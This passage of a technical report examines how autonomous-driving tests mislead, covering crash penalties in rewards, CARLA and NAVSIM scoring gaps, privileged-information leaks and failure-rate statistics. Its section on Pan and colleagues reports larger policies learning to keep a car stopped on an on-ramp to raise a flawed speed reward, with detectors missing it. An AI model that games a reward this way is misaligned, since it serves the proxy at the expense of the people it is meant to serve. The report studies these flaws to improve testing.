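Two rewards did rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before the reward would favor leaving it parked. One of the two was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for getting across. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

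0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 0.835, so this reward favors driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. To lower that threshold to one crash in 10,000 crossings, a designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 18,000. The stricter of the two rewards still favors driving at about one crash per kilometer, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

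A reward that fails these checks won't necessarily produce a policy that crashes, since a safe arrival still earns more than a collision. The flaw matters when avoiding a crash requires giving up a lot of progress, or when the policy drives so badly that leaving the car parked would be better. The sums also weight all rewards equally, whereas most of the publications gave later rewards less weight during training.

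Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small, because a policy that still crashes often may learn never to move if the penalty is huge. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

### When more capable policies make traffic worse

Pan and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments on flawed rewards also included the Atari game, studied what happens when a policy gets better at collecting such a reward. In their traffic experiments, a neural network controlled some of the cars on a simulated road, and the IDM controlled the rest. The true goal was short journeys with little acceleration. The researchers trained policies on four imperfect versions of it:

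- too small a penalty for acceleration
- too small a penalty for changing lanes
- average speed in place of journey time
- speed measured only near a merge

The first version did no harm. With each of the others, the true reward fell abruptly once the network was large enough.

The clearest example is a highway on-ramp where the reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 20 m/s if the car on the ramp stays there, and all 21 travel at 18 m/s if it merges. Stopping it raises the average speed from 18 to about 19 m/s, because 20 cars each go 2 m/s faster and only one stands still. But the people in that car never arrive, so the average journey time rises sharply.

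Besides model size, it mattered how finely a traffic policy could choose its acceleration. With finer control, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In most of the experiments, across traffic and other tasks, the two rewards still tended to rise and fall together after training, so a developer who checked only for that correlation would have missed the problem.

The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% in at least one setting. On the ramp, developers could reward short journeys instead of high speeds, but they would first have to know which part of the reward is wrong.

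### A leaderboard that rewarded stopping

CARLA's public leaderboard ranks systems by a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor started at 1 and shrank by a fixed proportion with each infraction, for example by half for hitting a pedestrian.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that a car could raise its score by giving up early. They estimated that each kilometer of driving multiplied their system's penalty factor by 0.43. After d kilometers of a route of length L, the expected score is therefore

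100 × (d / L) × 0.43ᵈ

The score peaks after about 1.2 kilometers of driving, whatever the length of the route. Driving one more kilometer nearly doubles the distance but multiplies the penalty factor by 0.43, so the score drops by about a fifth.

The researchers programmed their car to stop after 1.5 kilometers. On validation routes averaging about 12 kilometers, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. The researchers worked out the stopping point themselves, so the neural network had not learned this behavior. None of the high-scoring entries completed more than about 18% of the test routes, so the researchers suspect that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not, though a car can also fall short because it gets stuck.

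Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed penalizing infractions per kilometer, so that a car with a steady infraction rate would always gain by continuing. CARLA's developers agreed that early stopping went against the spirit of the competition, but they chose a different formula, given in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of each infraction's coefficient)

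At a steady infraction rate, continuing now always raises the score, but a car can still score higher by stopping before an unusually dangerous stretch. Suppose a car's infractions add 1 to the sum for every kilometer of a 10-kilometer route. It scores 8.3 if it stops halfway and 9.1 if it finishes. If each kilometer of the second half adds 3 instead, finishing lowers the score to 4.8.

### Driving the wrong way for full marks

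NAVSIM's original score multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions and leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. The benchmark also measures whether the car drives in the right direction, but that measurement had no weight in the score. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans with similar speeds and safety margins, but one plan in each pair ran against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 meters on average. The average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.00002.

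Reinforcement learning on this score can reduce a planner's compliance with driving direction. ReCogDrive-2B, the planner whose planned acceleration rose so much, improved its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its driving-direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures.

NAVSIM's second version lowers the whole score for wrong-way driving and also checks lane keeping and more aspects of comfort. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans under the new rules, ReCogDrive-2B's gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive's second version had outscored its first by 0.029, but under the new rules the difference was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. Because several rules changed at once, these drops don't show how much of the earlier gains came from ignoring the direction of traffic.

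nuPlan has a smaller gap in its comfort rule, which only records a pass or a fail. Reinforcement learning raised one planner's closed-loop score by 0.067 in IDM traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its peak jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also rose by about 0.2 m/s³. That is small compared with the 5 m/s³ limit that Hajieghrary and colleagues use, so passengers might not notice it, but a pass-or-fail rule would also hide a much larger increase below its limit.

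### Losing marks for not copying a human

Some scores penalize good driving because it differs from a recording. Hajieghrary and colleagues found this in their own 25 rules, which they used to compare their planner with recorded human drivers in 150 Waymax scenarios. Two rules required the car to stay within 2.4 meters of the human's position, or within 4 meters of it with a similar heading. The human's recorded path always scores 100% on these rules, however badly the human drove.

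The planner scored 10.1 percentage points lower than the recorded drivers on those two rules, but only 0.04 points lower on the 16 rules about safety and traffic law. It lost to the human driver in 44 scenarios and won in 32 when all 25 rules were counted, but lost in 30 and won in 34 when only those 16 were. The researchers recommend reporting similarity to the human separately from driving quality.

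The planner nearly tied with the replayed human across the 16 rules, but it did worse on some important ones. Its compliance was 2.9 points lower on the rule against crossing the road edge and 2.3 points lower on speed limits, while it was 2.6 points higher on following distance. Keeping a longer gap doesn't make up for leaving the road. Some of the gain may also arise because a replayed human can't respond when simulated cars behave differently from the recorded ones.

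According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, nuPlan's closed-loop score has no rules that require a planner to match the recorded path, but it does compare the planner's progress with the human's. *Shift & Drift* (2026) explains that a planner has to cover at least 20% of the distance the human covered along the route, and that it scores higher as it gets closer to the human's total. A planner can choose another lane without losing points, but it may lose some for obeying a speed limit that the human broke.

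Dropping progress from the score altogether would reward a car for never moving, because a stationary car breaks very few safety rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore suggest measuring progress as a share of the assigned route's length. Their planner scored 0.91 on that measure, compared with 0.93 for the recorded drivers and close to zero for a planner that did nothing.

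## What happens when a driving agent knows things no real car could know?

A simulator stores the exact position and speed of every road user, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. How this privileged information affects safety evidence depends on where developers use it.

Developers may give information that no real car could have only to a "teacher" policy, which trains a "student" policy. They then test the student on sensor data alone. The teacher's extra information can't inflate the student's score in that test, although it can make the student drive worse. Developers may instead give a planner exact positions during the test, in which case a pass is no evidence about crashes that begin with a missed or late detection.

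Information can also leak through an input that a real car would have, such as its own speed. In a particular test, that input may reveal the right answer, so a policy can score well without using its cameras. The image distortion that guided PilotNet was such a leak. Leaks are the hardest problem to notice because the test looks like a fair test of a sensor-based system.

### A teacher with an exact map

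A network that learns to drive from camera images has to learn to interpret a scene and to choose an action at the same time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, separated the two tasks:

1. A hand-written autopilot with access to CARLA's internal data drove for about four hours while the researchers recorded it.
2. They trained the teacher to predict the autopilot's path from an exact overhead map, which marked the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in a 64-meter square. They also shifted and rotated the map so that the teacher learned to return to its lane.
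3. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's path from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".
4. They let the student drive, and the teacher supplied the correct path from every position the student reached, including those where it had gone off course.

The teacher could also supply a path for every command at once, so the student learned the path for a left turn even when the route went straight.

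Most of the benefit comes from these extra answers. A student that directly imitated the autopilot completed 20% of the routes in a new town and new weather. When a teacher only labeled the existing recordings, for the command in force at the time, the student completed 16%. Letting the student drive during training raised this to 64%, having the teacher answer for every command instead raised it to 96%, and doing both raised it to 100%. That benchmark didn't count collisions or red-light violations as failures. On a stricter one, in which a serious collision ended the run, the student succeeded in 85% of runs in dense traffic and new weather.

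Testing teacher and student on the same routes helps show what causes failures. In a later version of CARLA, on empty streets in new weather, the student completed 70% of routes and the teacher 100%. The teacher's exact map is the same in any weather, so the student's failures probably came from its vision. In dense traffic and familiar weather, the student completed 51% and the teacher 46%. Exact information gave the teacher no advantage here, so better cameras would probably not have fixed most of the student's failures.

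Chen and colleagues defend the method by saying that the final policy uses no privileged information. This is a good defense, because a car's safety depends on what it does with the inputs it has on the road, and a poor teacher lowers the student's test score instead of inflating it. But the developer has to keep privileged information out of the whole test, including the route guidance and the software that turns a planned path into steering. The test also takes place in a simulator, which has other errors, and Chen and colleagues left trials on a real car to future work.

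### Braking for a hidden pedestrian

Suppose a teacher drives past 100 parked vans and brakes at the five that have a pedestrian behind them. The student's camera images look the same in all 100 cases, so the student can't learn when to brake. Training that favors the most typical answer will teach it to drive on. The recordings will also contain few examples of hard braking for a pedestrian who suddenly appears, because the teacher will already have slowed down.

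In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote a rule-based CARLA teacher called PDM-Lite to reduce this mismatch. The new teacher ignores road users and traffic lights that the student's cameras can't capture, including those obscured by darkness or bad weather. It also drives no faster than the surrounding traffic, because the student doesn't receive the speed limit.

The original teacher also had exact speeds and accelerations, which let it pass safely through gaps that a student would misjudge. The new teacher brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

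The researchers trained the same network on the same amount of data from each teacher, then made further changes to the network. They tested the resulting networks on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 kilometers, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 meters, each built around one difficult situation. The table gives CARLA driving scores out of 100, and each row includes the changes above it.

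| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher limited to what the student can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Route guidance combined with the scene earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three navigation points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More varied data and additional sensors | 62 | 95 |

Changing the teacher raised the student's Longest6 score by half, well beyond the variation between training runs. The two teachers' own scores were almost identical, at 73 each on Longest6 and about 97 on Bench2Drive. The student therefore improved because it could imitate the new teacher more successfully, not because the new teacher drove better. Zimmerlin and colleagues had already found that the teacher's driving style significantly affects the policy that learns from it.

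The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hidden pedestrians, because Nguyen and colleagues made the teacher more cautious while also restricting its view. About half of the gain on Longest6 also came with the extra data and sensors. In a town new to the student, the final version scored only 4.0 on a measure that adjusts for route length, compared with 2.1 for the earlier student and 58.5 for PDM-Lite.

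A student can also pick up cues that the teacher never used. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner on exact object positions to imitate PDM-Lite, then moved objects to see what it responded to. PDM-Lite starts to steer around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the recordings the lane was always clear when the car was turned. When the researchers rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees in front of an obstacle, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though oncoming traffic was blocking the way.

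In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. CARLA arranges the parked cars in a recognizable way, so the planner learned to brake before the car moved. CARLA times the maneuver according to the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early also delayed the cut-in. The planner had never encountered a late cut-in. When the researchers placed the ego vehicle less than 6 meters from the parked car, the planner drove on at 36 km/h, which led to a collision.

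### Following points instead of the road

CARLA describes a route as a series of target points in the center of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average. They are meant to guide the policy along the route, but they also mark where the lane is.

This leak explains why policies that learn only from recordings of good driving rarely drifted off course in CARLA, though such policies should drift, as comma.ai's first network did. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) replaced the target points with plain commands such as "turn right" in two driving networks, TransFuser and AIM. A deviation in the table is a wrong turn or a departure of more than 30 meters from the lane.

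| Network | Guidance | Route completed | Deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Target points | 84% | 0 | 39 |
| TransFuser | Commands | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
| AIM | Target points | 86% | 0 | 26 |
| AIM | Commands | 50% | 0.96 | 27 |

Without the points, both networks got lost about once per kilometer. A developer who compared only driving scores would have missed the effect on AIM, whose score barely changed because a car that stops early has fewer chances to incur penalties.

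Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lane. The policies with target points planned a path straight toward the nearest point, which brought the car back to the lane center. In one test, the version with only commands got stuck on a sidewalk. Steering toward a point becomes dangerous when the next one lies beyond a bend, because the direct path cuts the corner. In one such case, TransFuser steered toward the point and planned a path into the opposing lane, although the road map it predicted from sensor data was fairly accurate.

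TransFuser averaged out the layout of the scene before choosing a path, which may have made information about the road harder to use. When the researchers kept the layout, collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Training on shifted and rotated camera views, which show the model how to recover when it is off course, reduced them to 0.10.

That didn't remove the habit entirely. Nguyen and colleagues found that a later version of TransFuser would steer hard toward a point in a neighboring lane, ignoring traffic, or toward one inside an obstacle. After they made it depend less on the points, it committed most kinds of infraction less often but left its route more often, because it no longer steered sharply back to the next point.

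Real cars have navigation systems too, so target points aren't privileged information in principle. But Jaeger and colleagues warn that real maps and positioning may be less accurate than CARLA's. If a map is off by half the width of a lane, a policy that steers toward its target points will drive along the lane marking.

The same error can come from the testing software rather than the policy. In Bench2Drive, a default controller turns the policy's planned path into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that this controller often steers toward the target point instead of along the path, in some scenarios for more than half of the run. It does so whenever steering toward the target point requires a smaller steering angle, which can cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

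UniAD and VAD are widely cited networks that plan from camera images. Without the substitution, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.4 to 19.8, so most of its score had depended on the controller. VAD's score stayed at about 52. A car with no sensors, which drove toward the target points at a constant 5 m/s, scored 48.6.

The points also appeared much farther away in the test than in training. For UniAD, the median distance was 65 meters in the test and 5 in training. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3, although differences of six or seven points on ten routes could be partly chance. These faults don't make every Bench2Drive score meaningless. Of the eight systems the researchers examined, only UniAD and VAD used the default controller, and the strongest sensor-based system scored 94 on the full set of routes.

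### Planning from the car's own motion

A real car knows its own speed. In an open-loop test, though, that speed comes from a recording, so it reflects what a human driver has already decided. Suppose the driver is traveling at 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian. A program that continues this motion will predict that the car travels 14 meters in the next two seconds, which closely matches the human's path even though the program never detected the pedestrian. In closed-loop simulation, the car wouldn't be braking unless the policy had already responded to the pedestrian.

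Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. The network received 21 numbers and no sensor data about its surroundings. It predicted the human driver's path over the next three seconds with an average error of 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 meters for VAD.

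With only the car's recent path as input, the error was 0.97 meters. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, adding speed reduced it to 0.35, and adding a turn command reduced it to 0.29. The command contained part of the answer, because the researchers followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 meters sideways in the next three seconds.

Their network's plans collided with other road users slightly more often than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819.

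In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without the past path and called their version Ego-MLP. They also measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Average error | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
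| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.8% |

Driving straight ahead at the current speed gives a lower average error than UniAD does with only camera input. This is possible because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight. The ranking is very different in the last column, which shows how often plans leave the road. Without data on the car's own motion, UniAD has almost three times Ego-MLP's average error, but its plans leave the road less often. Average error, the usual measure, had ranked planners that matched the human's speed above planners that stayed on the road.

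VAD itself relied heavily on the shortcut. When Li and colleagues replaced its camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, the plans became wildly unrealistic.

The shortcut works less well on later benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a plan by its simulated result instead of its distance from the human's path. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a planner that receives only the car's own motion scores 65.6 on NAVSIM, while a human scores 94.5 and an earlier camera-based network 83.8. NAVSIM's second version also uses reconstructed images to test the planner from nearby positions that the recorded car never occupied. In that version, the planner without cameras scores 12.7, compared with 51.3 for a planner with privileged information. The scoring rules also changed, so the new starting positions may not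 explain the whole drop.

A good NAVSIM score still doesn't show that a policy responds to pedestrians. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested this by removing a pedestrian from each of 246 scenes and comparing six policies' plans before and after. A change counted as a response only if the plan moved by at least half a meter, and by more than it did when the researchers made the scene look like night. At the recorded speed, only 35 of the 1,476 combinations of policy and scene qualified. Many pedestrians near a road don't require a change of plan, so the low number alone doesn't prove bad driving. More worryingly, the policies also didn't give pedestrians more room in scenes that called for harder braking.

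### What exact positions leave out

Many planners receive exact object positions even in testing, as in the low-fidelity tests of Autoware Mini. These tests help find planning defects, because a failed detection can't have caused the crash. But a real perception system detects some objects late, misses others and reports some that don't exist. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to collisions, also includes wrong distances and speeds among those errors.

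A half-second delay in detecting a pedestrian can change the result of a test. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 meters in that time. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 14.1 meters to stop, or 21.6 meters with the delay. If the pedestrian is 18 meters ahead, a simulated car given exact positions without delay stops almost 4 meters short. A real car with the half-second delay would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

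A simulator that gives a planner exact positions also leaves out false detections, in which a real car's sensing system reports an object that isn't there. A planner that brakes at the first report of an obstacle does well in this simulator because every report is true, but on the road it may brake hard for a shadow. A planner that waits for a second report loses time in the simulated test but may be safer in traffic, so the test can rank the two planners in the wrong order.

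The effect on a whole driving system can be large. PlanT 2.0, with exact object data, scored 28.6 on CARLA's long validation routes, while the best sensor-based system in the comparison scored 4.9. The two systems differ in other ways, so perception may not explain the whole gap. In a closer comparison, Chen and colleagues trained one network to predict the teacher's overhead map from camera images and another to drive by the predicted map. The predictions were good on recorded data, but in a new town the car completed at most 65% of routes. When the car strayed slightly from familiar situations, the map became wrong and the driving failed.

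A perception error model is a compromise between giving the planner exact positions and fully simulating the sensors. The simulator starts with the true list of objects, and the model deletes, shifts or delays some of them before the planner receives the list. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to nuScenes data and used them to test Apollo with a camera, with LiDAR and with both. Their method doesn't require a model of the sensors.

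*CoPEM* (2022) sets the chance of detecting an object equal to the fraction of its surface that the car's sensors could pick up, so a pedestrian who is three-quarters hidden has a 25% chance of being detected. The model also adds a random position error with a standard deviation of 1 meter in each direction. A version for cars that share detections with others adds delays of up to 1.5 seconds.

The timing of missed detections matters as well as their number. Suppose two perception systems each miss the car ahead 10% of the time, but one loses it for a tenth of a second at a time and the other for two seconds. Both would get the same score if only missed frames were counted. At 15 m/s, however, the ego vehicle travels 1.5 meters during the short gap and 30 meters during the long one. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) models these gaps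 with a Markov chain, a random process that switches between "detected" and "missed". One setting controls how often the object is missed overall, and the other controls the average length of a gap, up to 10 seconds. The researchers ran every test at least 30 times because a single run might have no gap at a critical moment.

These models are only as accurate as the data used to fit them. Ordinary recordings contain few pedestrians stepping out at night in heavy rain, so a model fitted to them may greatly underestimate how often the perception software misses such a pedestrian. A software update can also change the pattern of errors, and the developer then has to refit the model before relying on new test results.

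## How do false and missed failures distort coverage and failure rates?

The share of tests that fail during a search depends at least as much on the search as on the driving system. Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini in the pedestrian scenario with several search methods, keeping the driving software and the ranges of speed and distance the same. Confirmed failures made up 2.5% of the tests when the search used only the low-fidelity simulator, 21% when it used only the high-fidelity one, and 60% with SimFusion. A better search runs more of its tests on scenarios that make the car fail, so its failure rate is higher even though the car is equally safe.

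A failure rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose the most abrupt cut-ins make up one in 100,000 driving scenarios, and a car fails in one in ten of them. Left turns make up one in 20 scenarios, and the car fails in one in 10,000 of them. In a million scenarios, the car would then fail, on average, in one of these cut-ins and five left turns. But a search would probably return hundreds of failed cut-ins and might never find a failed left turn.

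Zhao and colleagues point to an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may therefore improve safety less than fixing a few faults that cause failures more often. Deliberate scenario selection can find the important faults faster or slower than random driving, depending on where those faults are. If a tester divides driving into 100 types of scenario and tests each equally, a type that makes up 0.1% of driving gets ten times as many tests as in random driving, while one that makes up 20% gets only a twentieth as many.

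### A million random scenarios

A tester can estimate a failure rate by drawing scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur on the road. The share that fail estimates the failure rate in the simulator, which may be very different from the rate on the road.

Suppose the true probability of failure is 1 in 100,000 and the tester runs a million scenarios. About 10 of them would end in failure on the road. If the simulator reproduces half of these failures and wrongly fails 1 in 10,000 safe scenarios, it reports about 5 real failures and 100 false ones, so the raw failure rate is about ten times too high. If engineers then remove every false failure and no real ones, 5 failures remain and the rate is half the true one, because removing false failures doesn't restore the missed ones.

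When real failures are rare, even a simulator with a low error rate can report more false failures than real ones. For example, if only ten in a million scenarios are real failures, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 false failures.

If the developer knows both error rates, a formula can correct for them. Let p be the true failure rate, q the reported rate, s the share of real failures that the simulator catches, and f the share of safe scenarios that it fails by mistake. The reported rate is then sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

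p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 105 per million, f is 100 per million and s is 0.5, so the formula gives the correct p, 10 per million. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. They call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, according to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026).

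The formula is right on average but almost useless in this example. The number of reported failures varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √105, or about 10, while real failures contribute only 5 to the total. If the simulator reports 95 failures, the corrected rate is −10 per million. The estimate is negative about 30% of the time, and its standard error is about 20 per million, twice the true rate. The tester would have to run about 420 million scenarios to reduce that error to a tenth of the true rate.

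Even that calculation assumes f is known exactly. Suppose the developer measures it on 4 million scenarios known to be safe on the road. The simulator would report failures in about 400 of them, give or take 20, an uncertainty of 5%. The original count had 100 false failures, so a 5% uncertainty is 5 failures, as many as the real ones.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

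The error rates also have to come from scenarios comparable to the ones being corrected. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, the simulator detected 5 of 6 real failures and wrongly failed 3 of 17 safe runs (18%). In their full set of simulated scenarios, 2% failed. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an impossible failure rate of −24%. The researchers had picked the track cases by hand, and a simulator that wrongly failed 18% of safe scenarios in general could not have produced a failure rate of 2%.

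### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Random sampling wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. Importance sampling instead tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and gives each one less weight in the result:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

weight = (probability of the scenario on the road) / (probability of the scenario in the test)

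For example, if abrupt cut-ins make up 1 in 10,000 scenarios on the road and 1 in 10 in the test, each cut-in run has a weight of 0.001. If 1,000 runs include 100 cut-ins and 20 of these fail, the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 failures per 100,000 scenarios. A random sample would need about 50,000 runs, on average, to contain one such failure.

The weights correct for the tester's choice of scenarios but not for the simulator's errors. If 15 of the 20 failures are spurious, the estimate is four times too high, and adding more runs will not correct it.

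*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) is an early example of applying this approach to whole driving systems. Its goal is to estimate the probability, in standard traffic, that a safety measure such as the time to collision falls below a threshold. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial trucking system in which random sampling found no failures, but adaptive stress testing and a sampler based on a diffusion model both found some.

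Testers rarely know in advance which scenarios are dangerous, so many samplers learn this as they run. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, picks out those with the smallest safety margins, shifts its sampling toward them and repeats. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into more common steps. It can estimate a probability of one in a million as the product of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use techniques like subset simulation but see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

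A simulator artifact can draw an adaptive sampler away from real failures. Suppose replayed cars hit the ego vehicle whenever it brakes in dense traffic, and the driving system also has a real defect that makes it fail to detect pedestrians on quiet streets. Runs in dense traffic have small safety margins from the start, so the sampler selects more of them. The first batch contains only a few of the pedestrian scenarios, and later batches may contain none.

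Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the resulting error can be large and undetectable. In their example, a single number with a standard normal distribution describes each scenario, and runs fail if the number is very high or very low. Suppose they fail above 4 (a probability of about 3 in 100,000) or below −3 (135 in 100,000). A sampler that has found only the upper region draws from a normal distribution centered on 4, so each draw has about one chance in a trillion of landing in the lower region.

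The estimate therefore settles at about 3 in 100,000 instead of the correct 138. It looks precise because the standard check compares the sampled results with one another, and they agree. In theory the estimate is still unbiased, because a draw from the lower region would have a weight of hundreds of millions, but no tester will ever run enough scenarios to get one. If the upper region is an artifact and the lower one is a real defect, the estimate includes only spurious failures.

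Sampling more widely makes a search less likely to miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three failure regions, where an existing adaptive method missed one region and gave a biased estimate. A distribution with heavier tails, which keeps producing some scenarios far from the failures already found, did much better.

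Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a classifier that may label safe scenarios as failures but never labels failures as safe, then estimate the probability of everything it labels as a failure. This guarantee holds only if every scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. Driving can violate this condition, since a car that cuts in faster may also be out of the way sooner. The limit also covers only failures that the simulator can show.

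### One published crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives Autoware a simulated licensing test and also estimates its crash rate, using importance sampling over about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track with intersections and roundabouts. The estimate was 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

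At each time step, each simulated human driver has some chance of mistakenly ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted these chances until the simulated drivers crashed about as often as real ones, at 2.93 crashes per million miles, with a similar mix of crash types. During the test, the software finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with Autoware and makes its dangerous maneuvers more common. The weights then correct for this increase.

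The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the estimated crash rate leaves out every crash that begins with a missed detection. The calibration shows that simulated people crash with each other at a realistic rate, but not that they respond realistically to Autoware, which sometimes stops where a person would not. The software also uses a model of a human driver in place of Autoware when it judges which maneuvers are dangerous, so situations that people handle easily but Autoware doesn't may get no extra testing.

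The laps revealed one such situation. When another car edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware changed its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug, but the test could easily have missed a rarer bug of the same kind.

The comparison with human drivers is still convincing because the gap is so large. Autoware would match the human rate only if 99.9% of its estimated crash rate were spurious. The same simulator would be much less useful for testing a car that is about as safe as a human driver. One false crash per 100,000 miles would raise Autoware's rate by only 0.3%, but it would make a car with the human crash rate appear more than four times as dangerous as it is.

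The exact multiple is less reliable. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulation platform, reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, which it describes as about 2,000 times the human rate. Between the two papers, Autoware's estimated rate fell by 28%, while the human rate used for comparison rose by 61%, from 1.86 to 3 crashes per million miles, so more of the apparent improvement came from the higher human rate than from Autoware's results.

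### What coverage counts

Developers also report coverage, which is the share of possible scenarios, or of known types of failure, that their tests have reached.

To measure parameter-space coverage, developers divide the range of each scenario parameter into intervals and calculate the percentage of interval combinations that contain at least one test. The pedestrian scenario in SimFusion has three parameters, so ten intervals for each give 1,000 combinations. The search for FrenetiX has ten parameters, which would give 10 billion. Developers can raise the percentage by choosing wider intervals. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage doesn't show how much risk remains, because it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs or how likely the car is to fail in it.

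Artifacts inflate this kind of coverage by making supposedly different tests identical. If a simulator's braking model ignores rain, tests on wet roads only repeat the tests on dry ones. The developer may then report 100% coverage of both conditions without having tested the brakes on a wet road.

Failure coverage is the number of clusters of similar failures that a method has found. This is more informative than a raw count of failures, which may consist mostly of duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the car drove. The trucking study groups failures with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which recordings differ.

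But simulator artifacts can form clusters too. Suppose a driving system has four real types of failure and the simulator adds six spurious ones. A search that finds all six spurious types and one real type has 70% coverage, while a search that finds all four real types and no spurious ones has 40%.

Sorokin and colleagues report the failure coverage in the table below. The surrogate method uses a trained model to predict the results of high-fidelity tests and runs the simulator only when the prediction is uncertain.

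| Search method | Autoware Mini, pedestrian | Autoware Mini, cut-in | FrenetiX, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity only | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| High-fidelity only | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Surrogate | 11% | 17% | 55% |
| SimFusion | 94% | 100% | 88% |

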